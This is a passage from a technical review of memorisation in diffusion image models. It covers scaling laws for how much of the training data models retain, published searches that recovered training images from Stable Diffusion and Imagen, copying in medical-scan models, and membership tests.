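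This learner depends strongly on its dataset when N is small. It stores the directions that the samples span, but it never reproduces a training sample.

### From one threshold to a scaling law

In the Gaussian case, all directions stop being dataset-specific at the same N. In real networks the change extends over more than a tenfold range of N. Pai and colleagues therefore assume that the data consist of independent groups of directions, some easier to memorise than others, and that a group of m directions behaves like the Gaussian case with d = m. The logarithms of the group sizes follow a bell curve centred on ln N_c, where N_c is the critical training-set size. Their scaling law is

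model information ≈ F(P) + c(P) × average over groups of [m × i(N/m)]

where i is the function in the table and F(P) is a floor that remains however large N becomes. Both N_c and c(P) are powers of P. The law has nine constants to fit: three for the floor, two each for N_c and c(P), one for the spread of the group sizes, and one that takes the place of ln(1/σ).

### Three regimes on ImageNet

The main study used U-Nets with 6.7 to 83 million parameters, trained without labels on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet photographs (d = 12,288). Pai and colleagues trained four networks for each combination of N and P, using twelve values of N from 10 to 100,000. The fitted law was usually within about 12% of the estimates.

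At small N, model information stays on a plateau of 66,000 to 94,000 nats, depending on network size, and most samples are copies (84% to 89% at N = 10). Model information drops steeply around N_c, and beyond that its excess over the floor shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. On a log-log plot, the slope of this excess between N = 4,000 and N = 40,000 was −0.91 to −1.02 across the four network sizes, compared with −1 for a pure 1/N law.

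| Parameters (millions) | Critical size N_c | N at which half the samples are copies | N at which FID peaks | Floor in nats, all networks on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | 350 | 90 | 400 | 330 |
| 20 | 511 | 140 | 630 | 266 |
| 44 | 673 | 175 | 1,000 | 226 |
| 83 | 836 | 185 | 1,000 | 218 |

By the nearest-neighbour test, half of the samples are copies when N is about a quarter of N_c, and copies disappear just above N_c. Across all 48 combinations of N and P, the correlation between model information and the share of copies is 0.93. On CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and FFHQ, the correlation is between 0.84 and 0.97.

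The critical dataset size N_c grows slowly with the number of parameters P. It is proportional to P^0.345, so doubling the parameters raises it by 27%, whereas the threshold of Buchanan and colleagues for cluster models doubles. If each parameter stored one pixel value, the smallest network could hold 545 images and the largest 6,750. N_c is 64% of this limit for the smallest network and 12% for the largest, so the larger networks stop copying at dataset sizes well below what they could store.

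Training length probably accounts for part of this. Every network with up to about 6,400 training images received 10,000 steps, and the time at which copying begins is proportional to N. Longer training would presumably let the same networks copy larger sets, which would raise N_c. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same point about its own results. The share of novel samples rose from 34% at N = 512 to 100% at N = 1,024 for one U-Net, and from 17% to 84% for a larger one. Because training length was fixed, the networks trained on each image many more times when the set was smaller, so the position of the transition partly reflects the training length chosen.

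### Why FID worsens when copying stops

FID does not improve steadily as N grows. While a network copies, a larger training set helps, because the copies cover more of the true distribution. Just after copying stops, FID rises to a peak and then falls again. The largest CIFAR-10 network shows it clearly:

| N | Share of copies | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 710 | 60.7% | 30.6 |
| 2,900 | 0.1% | 89.2 |
| 6,500 | about 0% | 23.1 |
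| 50,000 | 0% | 7.8 |

At N = 2,900, the network generates new images, but they are blurred, like the average-looking faces that Wang and colleagues obtained at a similar N. Pai and colleagues relate the peak to the point N = d in the Gaussian case, where the learner has only just covered every direction and its smallest learned variance is still zero. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* reports a possibly related result about spurious patterns, which in the theory of associative memory are states that the memory settles into although nobody stored them. These patterns rose and fell quickly at the boundary between copying and generalising, whatever the size of the network. Of the first two CIFAR-10 models, the one that mostly copies has the better FID.

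### Forecasting a network outside the fit

Pai and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to only the three smaller ImageNet networks and forecasting the results for the 83-million-parameter network. The test included a training-set size, N = 250,000, larger than any in the fit. They forecast FID only in the range of the 1/N decline, which starts at about 3,100 images for this network.

| N | Model information, forecast (nats) | Model information, measured (nats) | Error of the forecast | FID, forecast | FID, measured |
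|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 42,600 | 41,700 | +2% | – | – |
| 630 | 31,700 | 20,100 | +58% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 19,200 | 14,200 | +35% | – | – |
| 4,000 | 1,219 | 1,098 | +11% | 58.2 | 59.9 |
| 16,000 | 357 | 395 | −10% | 46.1 | 46.5 |
| 100,000 | 247 | 240 | +3% | 37.2 | 33.3 |
| 250,000 | 235 | 221 | +6% | 33.5 | 28.5 |

At N = 250,000, the forecast of model information was within 7% and the forecast of FID was off by 15% of the forecast value. The model information result is a weak test of the law, because networks of this size all trained on the same 1.27 million images still had an estimate of 218 nats. Only about 3 of the 221 nats can come from differences between training sets, so the forecast was in effect a forecast of that 218-nat floor. The rows near N_c are a harder test, and there the forecasts of model information were up to 58% too high. The forecasts of copying were closer.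 They were 22% of samples at N = 400, against a measured 17%, then 3.3% against 2.7% at N = 630 and 0.1% against 0.4% at N = 1,000. From N = 4,000 on, the forecast was zero copies and the test found none.

FID forecasts were nearly exact at 4,000 and 16,000 images and then increasingly pessimistic, which suggests that quality improves faster at large N than the fitted line allows. Model information added little to these forecasts. In this range the dataset-dependent part of the law is almost exactly a power of P divided by N, so regressing FID on that part and on P is nearly the same as regressing it on N and P. Pai and colleagues also ran the simpler regression on N and P, and its typical error was 7.0%, compared with 6.6% for the one using model information. The data also do not separate the effect of N from that of training time, because the number of training steps rose in proportion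 to N above roughly 6,400 images.

### The floor, the cut-off and the constants

The floor exists because training has randomness of its own. If several networks learn from the same data, their outputs can't reveal the dataset, but they can still reveal the network:

information about the model = information about the dataset + information about the training run, given the dataset

The order of the training images and the random initial weights both contribute to the last term. Two errors inflate the estimate further, because the pool contains only two networks and the integral extends to very low noise levels that training seldom covered, where networks may disagree for no interesting reason. Pai and colleagues did not measure how much each source contributes. A value of 240 nats doesn't mean that a generated image holds 240 nats of information about which photographs were in the training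 set, because nearly all of it would remain if the training sets were identical.

The noise cut-off matters most at the other end of the curve, where models copy their training images. Such models have infinite model information at σ = 0, so Pai and colleagues stop the integral at σ = 0.0063, slightly less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. With this cut-off, their theory predicts a plateau of about 55,000 nats for a model that copies ImageNet pictures perfectly. A cut-off one tenth as large would add 28,000 nats. The choice of cut-off therefore partly determines the height of the plateau but hardly affects the 1/N decline.

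The fitted constants also differ from those predicted by the Gaussian theory that suggested the formula. On ImageNet, the constant that replaces ln(1/σ) should be about 4.5, but the fitted value is 13.75, which would imply noise of about a millionth of the spread of the data. Using the theoretical value instead more than doubles the typical error on ImageNet. On Fashion-MNIST, the fitted constant reached the upper limit of 148 that Pai and colleagues had imposed. It seems that the Gaussian theory gives a good shape for the curve, but that the fitted constants no longer have their original meaning.

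Two purely empirical curves with at least as many constants fitted ImageNet somewhat worse than this shape did, with typical errors of 14% against 11% on a logarithmic scale, and fitted CIFAR-10 almost as well. When fitted only to the smaller half of the ImageNet training sets, this shape missed the larger half by a typical factor of 2.6, compared with about 4.5 for the empirical curves. None of these curves can be reliably extrapolated far in N from data around the transition.

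All the networks are small, and the largest has about a tenth of the parameters of the denoiser in Stable Diffusion 2. None received labels or captions, but Gu and colleagues found that distinct labels can make a network copy a dataset it would not otherwise copy. The method also requires training several networks from scratch on independent datasets. Pai and colleagues leave open the problem of applying it to models that are already trained.

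### Why one measure falls while the other rises

Neural entropy and model information have almost the same formula. Both integrate a squared distance between the network's output and a reference denoiser, with the same weight σ⁻³. The reference is a denoiser for pure noise in one and the pooled denoiser in the other. If both measures average over the images that the models generate, and the networks' scores are accurate for their own outputs, a standard identity links them:

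average neural entropy = model information + KL(pooled outputs ‖ pure noise)

The first term on the right depends on the particular dataset. The second is what all the models have in common, and it approaches a fixed value as the pooled outputs approach the true distribution. For the averaging learner, starting from noise centred on zero, both parts are easy to calculate:

| N | Nats supplied per generated number | Part due to the particular dataset | Part common to all datasets |
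|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.048 | 0.502 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.0005 | 0.5000 |

The dataset-specific part falls as 1/N because larger training sets determine the mean more precisely, while the common part barely changes. For a U-Net trained on photographs, however, Premkumar found that neural entropy rises roughly as ln N. The dataset-specific part can't be rising, so the common part must be. With more photographs, networks learn more of what all photographs share, which model information excludes. The identity is only approximate for Premkumar's measurements, which average over real images.

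It also fits Premkumar's other result, that a plain network on sparse Gaussian data had a higher neural entropy at small N. There the dataset-specific part was probably large and shrank as N grew, while the structure to learn was simple. On CIFAR-10, Pai and colleagues' fit for a 20-million-parameter network falls from about 23,000 nats at small N to a floor near 100. If Premkumar's networks had copied their smallest training sets, a surplus about this large should have made their curve start high and fall.

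Adding up model information over training-set sizes turns its 1/N law into a logarithm. For the averaging learner, the sum over sizes 1 to N is ½ ln(1 + N), exactly the information that N numbers provide about a true mean drawn from a bell curve of variance 1. In general, a smooth model with k parameters has model information of about k/(2N), and the corresponding sum is (k/2) ln N, the classical law. The Gaussian case is consistent with this, because a covariance matrix has about d²/2 free entries, and setting k = d²/2 in k/(2N) gives the total model information, d²/(4N). Neural entropy is not a running total of this kind, so its logarithm does not follow from the 1/N law.

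The k/(2N) rule can be applied roughly to the ImageNet results. Subtracting the floor of 218 nats from the estimates for the largest network leaves 880 nats at N = 4,000 and 22 nats at N = 100,000, which correspond to k of about 7 million and 4.4 million. By this measure, the network's outputs vary with the dataset as if it had fewer than a tenth of its 83 million parameters. The value of k at N = 100,000 is uncertain because a small error in the floor would change it considerably.

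Incomplete training could still explain the growth of neural entropy, but Premkumar's MNIST results weaken that explanation, because neural entropy levelled off during training at each dataset size and the final levels still rose with N. Premkumar presents the logarithmic growth as an empirical finding with little explanation. Measuring both quantities on the same networks would show directly whether the common part keeps growing after the dataset-specific part has reached its floor.

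## What has been recovered from large deployed models, and which images are kept

Training a large image generator costs millions of dollars, according to *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023; often cited as Carlini et al.), so Pai and colleagues' method of training several networks on separate datasets is too expensive. Researchers can instead generate images with the finished model and look for training images among them. The two best-known searches examined version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, whose weights and training images are public.

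### Two searches of Stable Diffusion

In the earlier search, *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (December 2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues defined copying broadly, counting any generated image with an object or background that also appeared, nearly unchanged, in a training image. They drew 9,000 captions at random from a subset of 12 million training images, generated images from them, and used SSCD to find the closest match for each in the subset. About 170 outputs (1.88%) scored above 0.5 for similarity, and among these they saw a significant amount of copying. Some reproduced a whole scene with one picture on the wall changed, and others reused only a background.

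None of the outputs matched the training image whose caption was used as the prompt. A caption can therefore lead the model to reproduce a training image other than its own, and certain phrases did so repeatedly. When a prompt contained a stock phrase from wall art advertisements, the same sofa appeared about 20% of the time.

Somepalli and colleagues also tested smaller models, which copied less as their training sets grew. A model trained on 300 CelebA faces mostly copied them, one trained on 3,000 occasionally copied, and one trained on the full set generated faces no closer to the training images than those images were to one another. A latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet produced no clear copies among 1,000 images from each of 100 classes. Stable Diffusion trained on far more images than any of these models but still copied, so dataset size alone does not determine whether a model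 copies.

Nasr and colleagues used a much stricter definition of copying, because they wanted to know whether whole training images could be recovered. An output counted as a copy only if it typically differed from the training image by at most 0.15 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They expected the model to copy duplicated images most readily, so they took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in total. A model normally produces a different picture from each starting noise, so they looked for captions whose outputs were nearly identical and compared those outputs with the training images.

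This search recovered 94 training images. Visual inspection of the 1,000 strongest candidates raised the total to 109, although the paper reports 13 additions, which would make 107. Photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject made up 58% of the recovered images, products for sale 17%, and logos or posters 14%. About a third carried an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use.

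About 0.03% of captions yielded a copy, far below the 1.88% that Somepalli and colleagues reported, mainly because the two searches defined copying differently. Somepalli and colleagues counted a reused sofa in a new room as a copy. Under the stricter definition behind the 0.03% figure, neither that nor a recognisable new portrait of a public figure counted.

### A higher rate in Imagen

Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, Google's 2-billion-parameter text-to-image model, which the public could not download. They prompted it with the captions of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images and recovered 23 of those images. They then tried to recover images that occur only once in the training set. They chose outliers, meaning the images least similar to their nearest neighbours.

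| Model | Captions tried | Training images recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 (109 with visual inspection) |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 strongest outliers | 0 |
| Imagen | 500 strongest outliers | 3 |

Nasr and colleagues concluded that Imagen copies more than Stable Diffusion, and suggested that its larger network, longer training and smaller dataset explain this. The results for duplicated images only weakly support that conclusion, because the search of Stable Diffusion went much further down the list of duplicates. If all 94 of its copies came from the 1,000 most-duplicated images, its rate on comparable captions would be 9.4%, above Imagen's 2.3%. The outliers make a fairer comparison and show a clear difference, though it is based on three images.

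### Models of 2025 and 2026

No search of comparable size appears to have been published for a deployed model released in 2025 or 2026. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain that no collections of known memorised images exist for newer models, so they used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 500 prompts already known to trigger copying. In June 2026, *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* still described the search by Nasr and colleagues as the canonical attack and repeated its counts of 94 and 109.

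Outsiders cannot confirm that a generated image is a copy when a company keeps its training images private. The rates from 2022 and 2023 may not hold for newer models. Removing duplicates from the training set would lower the rate, while larger networks and longer training would raise it.

### Bytes of weights per training image

People often compare the size of a diffusion model's weights with the number of training images to argue that it cannot store those images. Nasr and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion has 890 million parameters, which take up 3.56 billion bytes at 32 bits each. They put the training set at 160 million images, while Somepalli and colleagues report that the model first trained on over 2 billion.

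| How the weights are counted | Bytes per image, 160 million images | Bytes per image, 2 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits per parameter | 22 | 1.8 |
| 16 bits per parameter | 11 | 0.9 |
| 3.6 bits per parameter, the rate Morris and colleagues measured in language models | 2.5 | 0.2 |

A 512-by-512 colour image takes 786,432 bytes uncompressed. Stable Diffusion reconstructs such an image from a latent of 16,384 values, which takes 6,144 bytes at 3 bits per value. Even the largest entry in the table, 22 bytes, is about 280 times smaller than this latent. Stable Diffusion therefore cannot hold copies of more than a small fraction of its training images.

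The figure of 22 bytes is only an average, so it does not limit what the network stores about any one image. A network could use 6,144 bytes for one image and nothing for the next thousand. Latents for all 109 recovered images would fit in 670,000 bytes, less than 0.2% of what the weights can hold at 3.6 bits per parameter.

If the network used its entire capacity for latents of this kind, it could store about 65,000 images, or 0.04% of the 160 million. The number it can reproduce at this quality probably lies between the hundred or so already recovered and this limit. The limit depends on a rate taken from another kind of network, and it would be higher for rougher copies, which take less space.

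In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, decided by the High Court of Justice on 4 November 2025, the English judge Joanna Smith considered whether the weights of Stable Diffusion store images in the legal sense. Getty, a photograph agency, had dropped its claim about the training itself because it accepted that there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. Smith rejected this claim. In paragraph 600, which the European Audiovisual Observatory reproduces, she found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and described the weights as the product of patterns and features learned in training. Getty had itself acknowledged that the weights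 do not store the works, according to Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, so we can infer little from the ruling about how the court would treat evidence of recovered copies. Getty appealed. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026.

### Duplicated images

Both searches linked copying to duplication. Somepalli and colleagues found that, on average, a randomly chosen image appeared 11.6 times in the training data, and an image that closely matched one of the model's outputs appeared 34.1 times. They had chosen their captions at random, so the search did not favour duplicated images.

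Nearly all the images that Nasr and colleagues recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. They warn that this figure overstates the role of duplication, because they searched only among the most-duplicated images. Even so, an image can be at risk when its copies make up less than one millionth of the training set, as 100 copies do in a set of 160 million.

Duplicates matter in the empirical optimum because its weighted average gives an image that occurs m times m times the weight. The image therefore dominates the average as if the training set had only N/m members. For 100 copies among 160 million images, the information needed to single out the image falls from 18.9 nats to 14.3. The network also trains on a duplicated image m times as often, so it should learn the image sooner if repetition matters, as Marion and Wu's batch-size results suggest.

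Captions can have a much larger effect than that. A caption unique to one picture acts like the separate label that Gu and colleagues gave each image. When all copies of a picture share a distinctive caption, the duplication and the caption together make the model more likely to retain it.

Duplicates also make it harder to tell what a model has retained from a particular file. Nasr and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 images hardest to confirm as training images were all duplicates, because an identical image might have been in the set instead. For the same reason, leaving out one copy, as in Dai and Gifford's experiments, might change the model's outputs very little.

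### Typical images and isolated images

Removing duplicates does not make all images equally likely to be memorized. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* tested this with strings from a grammar in which some rules applied more often than others. The training set had 20,000 distinct strings out of about 6.4 billion possible ones. On average, strings built from common pieces appeared among the model's outputs earliest in training.

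The experiment also detected copying of pieces before any whole string appeared. Some overlap with the training set is unavoidable, since a model that had learned the grammar perfectly would still produce some pieces that are in the set. The measure subtracts that overlap:

partial copying = (share of pieces found in the training set − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Suppose 40% of the generated pieces occur in the training set, compared with 25% for a perfect model. Partial copying is then 0.15/0.75, or 0.2, as if the model copied one piece in five and generated the rest correctly. This value rose before the first complete copies appeared, and it rose fastest for pieces made by common rules. For a time, the model produced too many common pieces and too few rare ones.

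The researchers found a similar order when they trained a model on 10,000 CelebA faces. They used the dataset's 40 yes-or-no labels for each face, such as baldness or lipstick, to estimate how common each combination of attributes was. The model copied faces with common combinations earlier in training. Just before copying became widespread, its new faces had common features more often than the training faces did.

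A second study from 2026 seems to point the other way. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, argue that a model is most likely to copy isolated images, those with few similar images around them. Let p be the probability that a random sample from the source falls within a certain distance of an image. The expected number of training samples in that neighbourhood is N × p. For a perfectly fitted model with very many dimensions, they show that

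- if N × p is far above 1, the model blends many nearby samples into something new;
- if N × p is far below 1, the model reproduces single training samples.

With 50,000 training images, a neighbourhood with a probability of one in a thousand contains about 50 of them, while one with a probability of one in a million usually contains none. For N training images, the boundary is at a probability of 1/N, where a neighbourhood contains one image on average. As N grows, copying should stop for common kinds of image before rare ones, so a model can generate new images of one kind while copying images of another.

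Merger and Goldt studied copying in U-Nets trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They measured how isolated each training image was by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. Among the outputs closest to a given training image, a larger share were copies when that image was more isolated, and this relationship weakened as the training set grew. CIFAR-10's aeroplanes and ships, which often have similar blue backgrounds, were copied less than its cars and trucks. Portraits of people wearing hats, which vary more than other portraits, were copied more.

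Some of this pattern could come from the nearest-neighbour test itself. A rough copy 3 units from its original counts as a copy if the next-nearest training image is 12 units away (a ratio of 0.25), but not if that image is 6 units away (a ratio of 0.5). Equally accurate copies are therefore easier to detect when the original is isolated. Merger and Goldt ran held-out images through the same procedure as a control, and the dependence on isolation nearly vanished. That control rules out an effect of the dataset's geometry on unrelated images, but not this effect on rough copies.

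The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The study of typical examples recorded when each training image first appeared among tens of thousands of outputs. A model generates common kinds of image more often, so a typical training image has more chances to appear. Merger and Goldt instead calculated what share of the outputs nearest to each training image were copies, which removes that advantage. They also judged isolation by pixel distance, while the other study classed faces as typical or rare by their attributes. A bald man in front of a plain wall may have rare attributes but be close to many other images in pixel distance. Applying both measures to the same networks would test this explanation.

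The recovery of three unique outliers from Imagen suggests that at least one large model is more likely to retain images unlike the rest of its training set. The same search of outliers in Stable Diffusion found nothing, and the images recovered from that model were highly duplicated.

### Copied foregrounds and backgrounds

A model can also keep one part of an image and change the rest. Di and colleagues developed a test for this that separates each image's foreground from its background, then compares the generated image with the training image as a whole, by foreground only and by background only. The test labels the generated image as a whole copy, a copied foreground, a copied background or no copy.

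Di and colleagues built the test because comparisons of whole images detected partial copies badly. They labelled 1,500 generated images by hand and compared the labels with the results from SSCD, which scores the similarity of whole images. SSCD separated whole copies from new images with 99.5% accuracy, but at its usual threshold it managed only 66.1% for partial copies. In both cases it ranked copies above new images almost perfectly, which suggests that most of the errors came from the threshold. A lower threshold might catch more partial copies, but a single score still could not show which part the model had copied.

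Di and colleagues also found that when they generated five images from each of the 500 known prompts, the outputs for many prompts matched more than one training image. With 20 images per prompt, the outputs for a single prompt matched as many as 17 training images. Some outputs that did not look like copies in the smaller experiment turned out to have exact counterparts when they generated more images.

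When researchers switched off the neurons that seemed responsible for copying, or removed some of a model's weights, whole copies became rarer, but partial copies that reproduced the foreground often remained. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) also describes partial copies as harder to detect and suppress than whole ones. If the same holds for other models, tests that compare only whole images may overstate how well a remedy works.

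### Small specialised datasets

Specialised models are often trained on only a few hundred or a few thousand images, the range where the controlled experiments found the most copying. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2025, first released in 2024), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues trained latent diffusion models on four sets of medical scans. Hospitals might hope to share synthetic scans from such models in place of real ones. The models took no prompts, and each generated as many scans as it had trained on. The researchers then compared the generated scans with the training scans, using a copy-detection network they had trained to tolerate rotation and small changes in contrast.

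| Scans | Training scans | Share of training scans reproduced | Share of outputs that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart arteries, 3D CT | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| Knee, 3D MRI | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| Brain, 3D MRI | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| X-ray, 2D | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

The ranges cover two model designs, except that only one was used for the X-ray set. On average, 37.2% of the training scans were reproduced and 68.7% of the outputs were copies. A check of samples by hand found that the detector had labelled up to about 15% of new scans as copies, but errors of that size cannot produce most of these figures. The rate for 10,000 X-rays is much higher than the near-zero rate Gu and colleagues found for 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The more tolerant detector may explain part of the gap, and the networks and training also differed.

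The table also shows that models copy some training scans more often than others. The heart model that copied most heavily produced about 222 copies, which would have covered around 60% of its 242 training scans if spread at random. They covered only 44%, with some patients' scans appearing repeatedly and others not at all. Generating more scans would probably have reproduced more patients' scans.

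### What a search of the outputs can miss

The number of images recovered from a model is a lower bound on the number it retains. Somepalli and colleagues searched less than 0.6% of Stable Diffusion's training data for matches. The model also reproduced Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which was in its training set but outside the part they searched, so they could not count it.

The search by Nasr and colleagues covered only captions of heavily duplicated images, and it flagged a caption only when at least ten of its 500 outputs were nearly identical to one another. If the model reproduces a training image in 1% of attempts with the right caption, it would produce about five copies in 500 attempts, and the chance of reaching ten is about 3%. The search would almost always miss this image, although anyone who used that caption a few hundred times would probably generate a copy. It would also miss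 training images that the model reproduces only when given an unusual prompt.

The number of samples matters for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and drew about a million images from them. Among these they identified 1,280 different training images, which is 2.5% of the dataset and one for every 820 images generated. Gu and colleagues found no copies in 10,000 samples from a network trained on all 50,000 images. The larger training set may explain this, but a small sample can also miss rare copies. Some of the 1,280 may not be copies, since Nasr and colleagues used the calibrated distance, which Kriplani and colleagues found unreliable where copies are rare.

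A membership test, which checks whether a given image was in the training set, shows that networks also hold information about images they do not visibly copy. Nasr and colleagues measured a CIFAR-10 network's denoising error on an image and compared it with the errors of other networks, some trained on that image and some not. The test identified 71% of the training images and wrongly accepted 1% of the others. The share of training images identified rose from 7% in poor networks to nearly 100% in the best. Longer training probably contributed to that rise, because the networks of different quality came from different stages of the same training.

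If an image has an even chance of being in the training set, a test this accurate gives about 0.47 bits of information about whether it was. Over the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, that adds up to about 23,000 bits, slightly less than one uncompressed CIFAR-10 image. The test therefore shows that the weights depend on nearly every training image to some degree, but recognising an image that someone already has takes very little stored information, far less than reproducing it.
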